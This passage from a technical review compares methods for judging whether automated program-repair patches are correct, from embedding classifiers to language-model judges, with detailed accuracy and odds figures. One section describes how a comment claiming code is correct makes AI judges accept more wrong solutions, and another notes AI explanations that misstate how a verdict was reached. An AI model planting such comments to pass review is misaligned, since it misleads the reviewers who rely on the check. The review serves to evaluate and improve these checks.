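APPT classified 79.7% of the 1,183 patches correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69.6% without fine-tuning, and to 72.5% when the encoder started from random weights instead of BERT's. *APPT* illustrates the gain over Cache with Math-53, a bug in which adding complex numbers ignored invalid values. The developers added the condition `isNaN || rhs.isNaN`, and the repair tool Jaid wrote the equivalent `(isNaN() || rhs.isNaN()) == true`. Cache rejected Jaid's patch, but APPT accepted it.

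These scores date from 2020 to 2023 and are now out of date. Even the newest of these systems builds on an encoder far smaller than current language models. The 2026 papers still reuse most of the systems' design choices.

### ComPass: learning which differences don't matter

Renaming a variable leaves a program's behaviour unchanged but can change an encoder's output considerably. ComPass tries to correct this with contrastive learning before it trains on any labelled patches. Its developers took 485,106 pieces of unlabelled code from the earliest versions of the Defects4J projects. They produced 1,234,020 variants by applying 18 rewriting rules that should preserve behaviour, such as renaming a local variable or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

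During this pre-training, the encoder processes the code in batches. Each piece of code has one rewritten variant in its batch, and the other pieces serve as contrasts. Let s⁺ be the cosine similarity between a piece and its variant, and s₁, s₂, … its similarities to the contrasts. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce

loss = −log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …) ).

With two contrasts at similarities 0.2 and 0.1, raising the variant's similarity from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.67. Minimizing the loss therefore trains the encoder to place variants close together and other code further away.

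One of the rules turns an `if` statement into a conditional expression. In the correct `clamp`, the last two steps could become `return hi if x > hi else x`, and ComPass would learn to give both versions similar vectors. Zhang, Shang and colleagues argue that this also makes the encoder sensitive to differences in behaviour. This claim is weaker, because pre-training contrasts each piece of code only with whatever else is in the batch. The batch would rarely include a version of `clamp` that returns 10, so the encoder is trained on few examples of almost-correct code.

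ComPass then fine-tunes the encoder and a small classifier on 2,274 labelled patches for Defects4J bugs, again adding rewritten variants, which bring the total to 10,983. The table shows the main comparison.

| Assessor | Accuracy | Overfitting patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODS | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 62.1% | 95.0% |
| Cache | 73.9% | 86.8% |
| BERT with logistic regression | 75.0% | 72.7% |
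| BERT with a support vector machine | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| PATCH-SIM | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| APPT | 82.0% | 79.9% |
| ComPass | 88.4% | 88.7% |

Two of the baseline results may be unreliable. *ComPass* also reports PATCH-SIM accuracies of 66.0% and 49.5% on two older patch sets, which are hard to reconcile with 81.3%. The GPT-3.5 prompt specified a field named "is_overfitting" in which 0 meant overfitting and 1 meant a genuine fix, so any answers that matched the field's name instead would have been scored backwards.

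The paper describes five-fold cross-validation, which splits the patches into five parts and tests on each part in turn. But ComPass's scores are exactly what a single part would give if the model rejected 196 of 221 overfitting patches and accepted 206 of 234 correct ones. APPT's scores match a slightly different test set, with 365 of 445 patches classified correctly. If the figures come from single test sets of this size, chance could shift each accuracy by three or four points. ComPass's lead over APPT is probably too large to be chance, but the contribution of contrastive learning is less certain, since accuracy without it was 84.7%.

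ComPass also reports a wrong verdict by its own model on a patch for Lang-7, a bug in code that converts text to numbers. The patch adds a check for a missing value, but the check can never run because an earlier one already handles that case. The model judged the patch correct, although it is labeled overfitting. In the published listing, the patch also deletes the faulty line that returned nothing for inputs starting with "--". That deletion must be what makes the failing test pass, because the added check never runs. Whether the patch is wrong therefore depends on the deletion, and the label may need rechecking.

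### How much the representation matters

An encoder can process code as a sequence of tokens, a syntax tree, or a graph that links statements by execution order and shared values. *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 representations on the 2,274 patches used in ComPass. It shares a lead author, Quanjun Zhang, with the ComPass and APPT papers. The table shows the accuracy of selected representations, each with its best-performing model.

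| Representation | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ODS's 202 features | Boosted decision trees | 75.9% |
| Weighted word counts | Boosted decision trees | 80.4% |
| Token sequence | Transformer | 82.5% |
| Syntax tree | Tree-shaped recurrent network | 82.9% |
| Graph of control flow and dependencies | Gated graph network | 83.7% |

The paper concludes that graphs work best, but the combined graph beat plain tokens by only 1.3 points, or about 28 patches. A graph of data dependencies alone did slightly better than the combined graph, at 84.0%. The choice of model can matter more, since a graph of control flow alone scored 75.6% with one kind of graph network and 83.2% with another.

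Combining representations helped a little. Averaging the predictions of the word-count and token models gave 85.4%, the best result in the study, while averaging all four types gave 83.8%. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that simple averaging does not capture how the representations relate.

The study also casts doubt on the benefits of pre-training. CodeBERT, the pre-trained model that Invalidator also uses, scored 83.2%, less than a point above a Transformer trained only on the labelled patches. In *ComPass*, removing pre-training cut accuracy by 12 points, to 76.2%. Model size probably explains the difference. BERT has 110 million parameters, too many to train from scratch on a couple of thousand patches, so the comparison in *ComPass* makes pre-training look more valuable than a comparison with a smaller network would.

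The researchers also tested the syntax-tree model on the 139 PATCH-SIM patches and report that it beat PATCH-SIM on every measure except precision. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 66% for PATCH-SIM, and it rejected 91% of the overfitting patches, compared with 57%. But the published scores imply that it accepted little more than a third of the 30 correct patches, whereas PATCH-SIM accepted them all. Rejecting every patch would give an accuracy of 78% on this set.

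### Clues that have nothing to do with correctness

Like ODS, these classifiers may score well partly by recognising bugs from their training data, because a random split can put patches for the same bug in both the training and test sets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened in their study, and that in practice nobody would have a labelled patch for the same bug.

The problem is worse when the set includes developer fixes. If the fix for `clamp` is in the training data with the label "correct", the classifier has in effect been given the reference patch. APPT's success on Math-53 may be an example. Its patch set contains 354 developer fixes for Defects4J bugs, probably including the one that Jaid's patch closely resembles. Removing exact duplicates, as both 2026 papers did, doesn't prevent this, because a copy with `hi < x` instead of `x > hi` is no longer an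 exact duplicate. Rewritten variants are a further risk unless every variant of a test patch is kept out of the training data.

Two results from the representation study fit this explanation. Word counts, which ignore the order of the code, beat ODS's features by more than four points. In the trees and graphs, the text of each node was more useful than its type in 79 of 85 comparisons. Zhang, Hu and colleagues think names such as `SetHeightValue` give the model information about what the code does. Such names also identify the patch's project and often the bug.

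Most of this advantage disappears on projects that are absent from the labelled training data. ComPass's accuracy fell from 88% to between 76% and 81%, depending on the project. Its encoder had probably still seen unlabelled code from those projects, since the pre-training code came from all of Defects4J. A user could also pre-train on a new project, but would have to do so for each one.

Holding out projects does not remove another clue, which is who wrote the patch, since developers wrote most of the correct patches in these sets. A rule that labels every developer's patch correct and every tool's patch overfitting would do very well on them without considering whether the code works.

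| Patch set | Correct patches written by developers | Accuracy of the authorship rule | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, before removing duplicates | 356 of 523 | 85% | 74% |
| *APPT*, smaller set | 354 of 535 | 85% | 80% |
| *APPT*, larger set | at least 24,689 of 25,589 | at least 98% | 99% |
| *ComPass* | 965 of 1,169 | 91% | 88% |

*APPT* attributes the near-perfect score on its larger set of 49,694 patches to simple bugs and plentiful training data. But a classifier could also reach that score by distinguishing developers' simple fixes from repair tools' patches.

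Repair tools also differ in how often their patches are correct. In the *ComPass* set, 187 of the 203 patches from Arja overfit, while 32 of the 45 from ACS are correct. Guessing the more common label for each source would be right for 92% of the patches, which is higher than any accuracy in the two 2026 papers. The classifiers' input doesn't include the source's name, and nobody has shown how far they infer it from the code, but a high score on such a set can't rule out that they do.

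Judging from its results, ComPass may accept anywhere from about 31% to all of the correct patches that repair tools write. Only about 17% of the correct patches in its set are machine-made, and it rejected 12% of the correct patches overall. The low figure would be right if all of those rejected patches were machine-made, and the high one if none were.

The range matters because a deployed assessor would judge only machine-made patches. Suppose one patch in ten is correct and ComPass accepts 11% of the overfitting ones, as it did in its test. If it accepts correct machine-made patches at its overall rate of 88%, about 46% of the patches it accepts will be correct. If it accepts only 31% of the correct patches, that share falls to about 24%. Separate scores for the 204 correct machine-made patches would show which estimate is closer.

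## Evidence from language models asked to judge a patch

An embedding classifier converts a patch into numbers and predicts a label from them using patterns learned in training. A language model judge receives the patch as text, along with a question and any other evidence that fits in the prompt, such as the bug report or a failing test. Its verdict can take several forms. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) includes a judge prompt that requires a score from 1 to 5. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) includes one that requires two to five sentences of reasons, followed by a probability that the patch is correct.

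A capable model could infer what `clamp` should do from the function's name, its parameters `lo` and `hi`, and the existing check, which returns `lo`. It could then conclude that returning 10 is wrong and give `clamp(7, 0, 5)` as an example. If the documentation states that the range excludes its upper end, the model also has grounds to reject `return hi`. But an outdated comment such as "caps x at 10" could mislead the model by supporting the wrong patch.

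### LLM4PatchCorrect: labelled examples in the prompt

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Patch Correctness Assessment with Large Language Model*, built a judge called LLM4PatchCorrect on StarCoder-7B, an open model trained on code. They did not train the model any further. Instead, they put the following evidence into each prompt:

1. up to ten similar patches from other repair tools, each labelled correct or wrong;
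2. a description of the bug, which in their published example is just the message from the failed test;
3. an execution trace from the buggy program;
4. the code of the failing test;
5. the percentage of lines and conditions that the tests cover, since passing tests with low coverage proves little;
6. the new patch, followed by "Q: It was wrong or correct? A: It was".

LLM4PatchCorrect compares the probabilities that the language model assigns to "correct" and "wrong" as the next word. If these are 0.03 and 0.05, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives "wrong" a probability of 0.05/0.08, or 0.625. LLM4PatchCorrect rejects the patch because that probability is above 0.5.

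The judge finds similar patches with a CodeBERT encoder that Zhou and colleagues trained on 153,652 small Java bug fixes. The training is contrastive, like ComPass's, but it creates similar pairs by running the same patch through the encoder twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off, whereas ComPass rewrites the code. The judge selects labelled patches whose cosine similarity to the new one is above 0.9.

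Zhou and colleagues tested the judge on patches from 22 repair tools, excluding each tool's own patches from the labelled examples used to judge it. Of 825 machine-made patches, the judge rejected 584 of the 646 overfitting ones and accepted 109 of the 179 correct ones. Acceptance raised the odds that a patch was correct by a factor of 6.3, compared with 3.1 for a fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier. The judge's accuracy averaged 84.4% across the tools.

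Most of this performance came from the labelled examples, as the next table shows.

| Evidence in the prompt besides the patch | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 0.42 |
| Bug description and trace | 75.7% | 0.46 |
| Failing tests and coverage | 76.0% | 0.43 |
| Similar labelled patches | 84.0% | 0.77 |
| All of the above | 84.4% | 0.80 |

Rejecting every patch would give an average accuracy of 76.0% on these tools. Without labelled examples, the model was no more accurate than that, and its AUC was below the chance level of 0.5.

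The test held out repair tools but not bugs, so an example could come from another tool's attempt at the same bug. Zhou and colleagues describe such a case for Closure-45, where a patch from the tool AVATAR removed the condition of an `else if`. The judge accepted this patch when given no examples. The closest labelled patch, which replaced the same condition with `true` and so had the same effect, was labelled wrong. With that example in the prompt, the judge rejected AVATAR's patch. This is useful if somebody has already labelled an equivalent patch, but it is closer to looking up the answer than to assessing the patch independently.

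LLM4PatchCorrect also scored 91.3% on patches for Bears, another collection of Java bugs, while its competitors scored below 50%. The published figures imply that every patch in this test was overfitting, so rejecting every patch would have scored 100%. Realistic patch sets are a harder test, and Williams and colleagues include LLM4PatchCorrect in their 2026 comparison.

### RePaCA: training a judge to reason

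*RePaCA* (Fuster-Peña, de-Fitero-Dominguez and colleagues, 2025) has Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a model with three billion parameters, write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The prompt contains the buggy code, the patched code, one solved example, and instructions to compare the two versions, consider whether the change addresses the cause of the bug, and check whether it works only for particular inputs.

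The researchers trained it with a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each patch, the model writes eight answers. Each answer earns up to 1 point for following the required format. A right verdict earns another 2 points if the patch overfits, or 1 point if the patch is correct. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight and makes the better answers more likely.

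Suppose the patch is the overfitting `clamp`, all eight answers have the right format, and two of them reject it. Those two earn 3 points each and the other six earn 1 each, for an average of 1.5. Training reinforces the two rejections, which are 1.5 points above average, and discourages the other six answers, which are 0.5 below.

The researchers chose the unequal rewards because the model was worse at recognising overfitting patches than correct ones. If a patch has probability q of overfitting, rejecting it earns 2q points on average and accepting it earns 1 − q. Rejection therefore earns more on average whenever q exceeds one third.

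RePaCA reached 83.1% accuracy on the 1,183 patches used to evaluate APPT, which scored 79.7%. RePaCA's published scores imply that it accepted about 80% of the correct patches and 14% of the overfitting ones, so its acceptance raises the odds that a patch is correct by a factor of 5.6. But on this set, labelling patches only by who or what wrote them would reach 85% accuracy.

The researchers also trained RePaCA on this set and tested it on APPT's larger one, which covers many other projects, to see how well it transfers. Its accuracy fell to 72.7%, compared with 60.5% for APPT trained on the same data. RePaCA rejected 79% of the overfitting patches and, judging from its other scores, accepted about 66% of the correct ones. The factor by which its acceptance raised the odds that a patch was correct therefore fell to 3.1. APPT rejected at least about three quarters of the correct patches.

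This is good evidence that RePaCA handles unfamiliar projects better than APPT does. It doesn't show how well RePaCA recognises correct patches from unfamiliar repair tools, because developers wrote nearly all the correct patches in the larger set. The published scores are also hard to reconcile with that set, because they imply that 53% to 55% of the tested patches overfit, compared with 49% of the full set.

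### Judges that can read the whole repository

A short snippet may not contain enough information for any judge to tell whether a patch is right. Fuster-Peña and colleagues give an example in which a patch makes the program write a backslash only when a setting called `escapeSingleQuote` is on. The surrounding code doesn't show whether that condition is right, but a judge with access to the repository could look up where the program uses the setting.

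In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested judges that could search a repository but not run its code. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues in Python projects that researchers use to score coding agents with hidden tests. In one example from Django, a Python web framework, two patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year. The first calls `format(year, "04d")`, which would work with Python's built-in `format`. But the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, so the patch crashes. A judge that relied on the familiar name considered the patches equivalent, while one that looked up the definition found the error.

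In the main experiment, judges compared 200 patches from a coding agent with the developers' fixes and predicted whether each patch would pass the same tests. Half of the patches passed. Some judges also had to fill in a template by stating what each patch changes, tracing every test through the code and drawing a conclusion from those traces.

| What the judge could do | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accuracy, Claude Opus 4.5 |
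|---|---|---|
| Read the issue and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the changed files in full | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Search the repository | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Search the repository and fill in the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Opus scored one point higher (two patches) when it searched the repository without the template than when it read only the issue and the patches. The template added six points but nearly doubled the number of steps. In the remaining errors, the judge skipped part of a trace, guessed what a library function did, or found a real difference and dismissed it as irrelevant.

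These figures are weak evidence about overfitting. The judge had the developers' fix and the test code, neither of which would exist for a new bug. The test results also served as the correct answers, so a wrong patch that passed the tests counted as correct. Ugare and Chandra mainly want to replace test runs with a training reward that takes fewer resources to compute, so predicting the test results is the right goal for their purpose.

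### Judges that can run code

SWE-Judge, described in *SWE-Cycle* (2026), reviews a patch and runs tests on it, but it takes some of its requirements from the official fix. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a more realistic experiment, in which three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 Django patches by coding agents. The models received only the issue, the repository and the patch, without the official fix or the tests used for scoring. They could run commands and write their own tests, but they had no internet access.

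All 90 patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Shen and colleagues labelled 55 of them wrong and 35 correct, mainly by running a stronger set of tests called SWE-ABS. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The table shows the share of wrong patches that each model accepted.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
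| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, although the difference for Sonnet could be due to chance. Opus at medium effort did about as well as at high effort and cost 20% less. But even the best setting accepted nearly half of the wrong patches.

Over all models and settings, the judges accepted the patch in 290 of 495 reviews of wrong patches (59%) and rejected it in only 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones (9%). Acceptance thus raised the odds that a patch was correct by a factor of only about 1.6. According to the SWE-ABS results, about 17% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark are wrong. At that rate, keeping only the patches that an average judge from this experiment accepts would raise the share of correct patches from 83% to 89%.

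Some of the accepted patches may have been mislabelled as wrong. SWE-ABS derives its tests from the official fix, so they can require details that are not in the issue. Shen and colleagues rechecked all the labels and changed eleven, seven of them because a test required a detail such as a particular helper name or message. A further analysis found that the issue might not require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 patches still labelled wrong. Without those 32, the results no longer show that high effort beats low effort for any of the models. But the 32 judgements were made by Opus 5.5, which was also one of the judges under test, so it could have missed the same requirements in both roles.

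Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that has a model review code before each upload. The company has a commercial interest in such reviews, but the results were unfavorable to the reviews.

### Comments and names that sway a judge

A language model judging a patch reads comments and names along with the rest of the code, so changing them can affect its verdict without changing the program's behaviour. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on solutions to programming contest problems. The dataset had 200 problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem and all the original comments removed. Models then judged each solution before and after a change that did not affect how it ran.

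A comment declaring the code correct made every judge more lenient. The table gives the results for Python.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted, before and after | Incorrect solutions accepted, before and after | Improvement in odds, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85%, 92% | 37%, 49% | 2.3, 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80%, 88% | 37%, 48% | 2.2, 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64%, 83% | 19%, 35% | 3.3, 2.4 |
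| Llama 3.1 70B | 49%, 83% | 17%, 42% | 3.0, 2.0 |

The comment raised the acceptance of correct solutions as well, so it would look helpful on a test set containing only correct code. But the last column shows that acceptance became weaker evidence of correctness.

Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect. They cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java solutions from 87% to 60%. Claims about the author mattered less. A comment suggesting that the author was a beginner lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Python solutions from 85% to 80%, and one suggesting that the author was an expert hardly changed it. Replacing variable names with random letters changed accuracy by an average of about four points across the judges, and usually made them more likely to accept a solution.

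Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before judging. This roughly halved the effect of the "correct" comment on incorrect Python solutions but barely changed its effect on correct ones. Gemini also became stricter overall, accepting 64% of the correct solutions instead of 80% when no comment was added.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway. A contest solution is also a complete program written to a precise task description, whereas a patch changes a few lines of a large project. Shen and colleagues hid the coding agent's messages and replaced its name on the patch so that neither would sway the judge, and they plan to study separately how a note from the patch's author affects the verdict. In practice, the agent usually writes the patch, its comments and its description, so if it has misunderstood the requirement, all three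 may repeat the mistake.

### Fixes the judge may remember

Like the models behind naturalness scores, a judge may have been trained on the public Defects4J fixes, so its score on old bugs may overstate its performance on new ones. The papers on LLM4PatchCorrect and RePaCA do not mention this in their discussions of possible weaknesses. StarCoder ranked patches worse than chance when it had no labelled examples, which suggests that memorized fixes did not help LLM4PatchCorrect much. This may not hold for larger models, which can memorize more.

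SWE-bench has the same problem, because its issues come from public projects. Ugare and Chandra argue that contamination doesn't affect their main comparison, since they used the same model with different prompts. Their argument holds only if every prompt leads the model to draw on memorized fixes equally, and a longer analysis may give it more chances to do so.

Shen and colleagues tested directly whether Opus 5.5 had memorized the official fixes. They gave it only the text of each issue and asked it to write the official fix. They then measured what share of the fix's changed lines it reproduced, leaving out lines already in the issue. A high share suggests that the model saw the fix in training.

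Opus was more likely to accept a wrong patch when it recalled the official fix, so contamination does not always inflate a judge's score. The judge may overlook the difference when a wrong patch closely resembles the fix it remembers. But this is only a correlation, and something else about the issues Opus remembered could also explain it.

### What a written explanation adds

The RePaCA paper presents the tool's written reasoning as a way for developers to see how it reached a verdict, but the paper's own examples suggest treating that reasoning with caution. In one, RePaCA rightly rejected a patch that added an oddly specific condition, but its explanation also criticised the patch for introducing a variable that the original code already used. In another, it rightly accepted a patch that made a method for adding complex numbers check both numbers for invalid values, but its explanation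 mentioned only one of the two checks and referred to inputs `a` and `b`, which the method does not have.

The researchers also found explanations in which the model described a patch as fixing the bug and then labelled it overfitting. Training did not discourage this, because it rewarded the format and the verdict but not the reasoning. They suggest adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning.

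Asking for more explanation can make the verdict worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that elaborate prompts can make a model more critical of correct code, or lead it to justify a wrong decision with a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached it. Ugare and Chandra's template did improve accuracy, perhaps because it required evidence for each test before the conclusion. But they scored only the final answers, so some correct answers may have come from faulty reasoning.

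An explanation is most useful when it makes a claim that someone can check. If a judge rejects the overfitting `clamp` because `clamp(7, 0, 5)` returns 10, a developer can run that call and compare the result with the requirement. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, most explanations for rejecting wrong patches identified the defect that the failing test had exposed, although two of the tested models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, assessed these explanations and no person checked their assessments. Most of the false rejections cited behaviour that the official fix shares.

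Acceptances are harder to check than rejections because the explanation has to support the claim that no input breaks the patch. A judge might accept the overfitting `clamp` and explain that it "limits values above the upper bound and passes all tests". This explanation is true for the tests, where `hi` is always 10, but it doesn't give the developer a specific call to try.

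## Comparisons of assessors on the same patches

Most of the scores in the preceding sections come from the people who built the assessor, using patches they chose. These patch sets come from different repair tools and contain different shares of correct patches, so a score on one set is a poor predictor of a score on another. A few research groups have run many assessors on the same patches. Their later sets more closely resemble what a developer would get from running a repair tool, and the assessors do worse on them.

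### Twelve methods on 902 patches

*Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* compared nine tools and three similarity rankings on the widely used collection of 902 patches, 248 of them correct. The table is calculated from the paper's published counts. The last column is again correct-patch recall divided by the false-acceptance rate.

| Method | Uses the developers' fix | Overfitting patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Improvement in odds |
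|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daikon invariants | Yes | 74% | 81% | 3.1 |
| EvoSuite tests | Yes | 54% | 99% | 2.1 |
| Randoop tests | Yes | 34% | 98% | 1.5 |
| DiffTGen | Yes | 31% | 98% | 1.4 |
| S3 ranking | No | 79% | 46% | 2.2 |
| ssFix ranking | No | 79% | 44% | 2.1 |
| CapGen ranking | No | 77% | 44% | 1.9 |
| PATCH-SIM | No | 39% | 78% | 1.3 |
| Anti-patterns | No | 33% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Opad with EvoSuite | No | 14% | 100% | 1.2 |
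| PATCH-SIM with EvoSuite | No | 26% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Opad with Randoop | No | 10% | 100% | 1.1 |

The three rankings benefited from information that no user would have. The researchers knew that the set contained 248 correct patches, so they labelled the 248 top-ranked patches correct and the rest overfitting. None of the other methods that work without the developers' fix improved the odds by more than a factor of 1.3.

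PATCH-SIM accepted all 29 correct patches in its developers' own test, but here it rejected 51 of 237. The two studies shared 24 correct patches, and PATCH-SIM's verdict changed on only one of them, so the drop comes almost entirely from the new patches. A correct patch for the bug Chart-19, which adds a check for a missing value, shows one cause. The project's failing test mixes missing values with ordinary ones, but Randoop generated a test with only a missing value. Because the generated test's trace looked unlike the failing test's, PATCH-SIM labelled the generated test as passing and then penalised the patch for changing that test's behaviour.

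The paper calls the methods highly complementary because at least one of the dynamic tools or anti-patterns caught 610 of the 654 overfitting patches (93%). But rejecting every patch that any method flags would also discard at least a fifth of the correct patches, since PATCH-SIM alone rejected 51 of them.

The researchers also trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, on eight similarity features. It rejected 583 overfitting patches and accepted 161 correct ones, so 69% of the patches it accepted were correct. They then combined the forest with PATCH-SIM and anti-patterns, rejecting a patch if at least two of the three rejected it. This combination rejected only 30 correct patches, compared with 87 for the forest alone, but it accepted 311 overfitting ones, compared with 71. The share of correct patches among those accepted fell to 41%. The researchers present the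 combination as an improvement, but it is one only if rejecting a correct patch is much worse than accepting a wrong one. The forest's own result is probably too high, because the researchers split the patches at random rather than by bug.

Overfitting patches from SequenceR, the neural repair tool, were unusually hard to detect. Of the 56, EvoSuite's tests detected 19, anti-patterns detected four, and Randoop's tests detected two.

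### The same methods on PraPR's patches

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested nine assessors on PraPR's 1,988 plausible patches, of which 83 are correct. Their paper, *A Large-Scale Empirical Review of Patch Correctness Checking Approaches*, is the published version of *Attention*. The experiments took 580 days of processor time. The next table compares the results for the similarity rankings, anti-patterns and ODS, described in earlier sections, with those for the dynamic tools.

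| Method | Overfitting patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Improvement in odds, PraPR | Improvement in odds, 902 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 82% | 30% | 1.7 | 14 |
| CapGen ranking | 96% | 6% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| S3 ranking | 96% | 5% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| ssFix ranking | 96% | 5% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PATCH-SIM | 43% | 70% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Opad with EvoSuite | 14% | 98% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Opad with Randoop | 18% | 82% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
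| Anti-patterns | 19% | 66% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The ODS figures are for the bugs in the older version of Defects4J. PATCH-SIM could run on only part of the set, and that part contained ten correct patches. The set as a whole contained 83, so the researchers again labelled the top 83 patches in each ranking as correct. Each of the three rankings had four or five correct patches in its top 83, while a random draw of 83 would contain 3.5 on average.

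With EvoSuite tests, Opad kept nearly all the correct patches. With Randoop tests, it rejected 18% of the overfitting patches and 18% of the correct ones, so its verdict gave no information about whether a patch was correct. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Opad is robust, because its figures stayed similar.

Both dynamic tools, Opad and PATCH-SIM, can misjudge a correct patch that deliberately changes what the program does. One correct patch removes a check that returned early when a value was missing. Without the check, Opad's tests, which were generated from the buggy program, triggered an exception later in the run, so Opad rejected the patch. Another correct patch changes `fa * fb >= 0.0` to `fa * fb > 0.0` in a condition for throwing an exception. Some passing tests that used to trigger that exception no longer do, and PATCH-SIM treats this as evidence against the patch.

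Developers' fixes often make larger changes of this kind. PATCH-SIM accepted only 110 of 175 developer fixes (63%), although its creators had measured 92% on a similar set. Opad accepted 86% with EvoSuite and 79% with Randoop. These assessors could therefore be less reliable for repair tools that write larger patches, even if the patches are good.

The BERT classifier with logistic regression held up better than Yang and colleagues suggest. It raised the odds that a patch was correct by a factor of 3.0 on bugs from the older version of Defects4J, compared with 2.4 in its developers' test. On the bugs added in the newer version, the factor was 1.6, though with only 34 correct patches. The area under its precision-recall curve, which Yang and colleagues point to as low, was 12% to 20%, but a random order would score only 4% to 5%, the share of patches that were correct. The lower factor on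 the added bugs is better evidence that the classifier had overfitted its training data.

### How many patches a developer would face

PraPR's exhaustive search produces far more plausible patches for some bugs than anyone would want to review. To see what a more ordinary run would produce, Petke, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *The Patch Overfitting Problem in Automated Program Repair*, ran ten repair tools under the same conditions on Defects4J. According to Williams and colleagues, 155 bugs had at least one patch after three hours. Excluding duplicates, the median was two patches per tool and bug, and the mean was 6.71 because a few bugs had dozens.

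A developer with two patches to read has little use for a filter. Petke and colleagues therefore proposed comparing every assessor with a developer who reads the patches in random order. If a bug has N patches, K of them correct, the chance of meeting at least one correct patch in n draws is

Pr = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The bug Lang-55 has five correct patches and eight overfitting ones. If patches are drawn at random without replacement, the chance that the first three are all overfitting is 8/13 × 7/12 × 6/11, or about 20%, so three draws include a correct patch about 80% of the time. Four draws raise this to 90% and five to 96%. Williams and colleagues call the number of draws needed for 85% confidence RS-85 and the number for 95% confidence RS-95. For Lang-55, these are four and five.

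### Six assessors under realistic conditions

Williams and colleagues (March 2026) looked for labelled sets in which every repair tool had run in the same environment with the same budget, and found two. The "classical" set, from the experiment by Petke and colleagues with an eight-hour limit, has 819 patches for 92 bugs, and 129 of the patches (16%) are correct. The other set has 170 patches for 50 bugs, all generated by the fine-tuned language model RepairLLaMA, and 63 of the patches (37%) are correct.

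The comparison covered six assessors: two static (MIPI and a tool that scores code naturalness), two dynamic (Invalidator and FixCheck), and two learned (LLM4PatchCorrect and a classifier that Tian and colleagues trained on labelled patches). Invalidator's published method uses the developers' fix, so its results may overstate how well it would work on a new bug.

MIPI crashed on more than half of the classical patches, so the comparison excludes it. The other five assessors ran on the 798 classical and 169 RepairLLaMA patches that all five could process. The table covers four of these assessors.

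| Assessor | Patch set | Correct patches accepted | Overfitting patches rejected | Precision | Seconds per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Classical | 45% | 87% | 40% | 8 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | RepairLLaMA | 37% | 77% | 49% | 10 |
| Invalidator | Classical | 92% | 35% | 21% | 186 |
| Invalidator | RepairLLaMA | 89% | 12% | 38% | 326 |
| Naturalness tool | Classical | 54% | 49% | 17% | 7 |
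| Naturalness tool | RepairLLaMA | 79% | 23% | 38% | 8 |
| Tian's classifier | Classical | 27% | 71% | 15% | 1 |

Accepting every patch would give a precision of 16% on the classical set and 37% on RepairLLaMA's, so only LLM4PatchCorrect was well above these baselines on both. It improved the odds that an accepted patch was correct by a factor of 3.5 on the classical set and 1.6 on RepairLLaMA's, compared with 6.3 in its developers' test. FixCheck took about a minute per patch. It kept the second-largest share of correct classical patches, and its balanced accuracy was 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

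To sum up both kinds of error in one number, Williams and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct patches accepted, TN the overfitting patches rejected, FP the overfitting patches accepted and FN the correct patches rejected. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and about 0 for guessing. On the classical set, LLM4PatchCorrect accepted about 57 of 127 correct patches and 87 of 671 overfitting ones, which gives an MCC of 0.30 (TP = 57, FN = 70, FP = 87, TN = 584). An assessor that rejected everything would judge about 84% of these patches correctly, but Williams and colleagues would give it an MCC of 0.

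MCC still depends on the share of patches that are correct, so values from sets with different shares are not directly comparable. The imaginary assessor from the beginning, which accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of overfitting ones, has an MCC of 0.70 when half the patches are correct and 0.47 when a tenth are.

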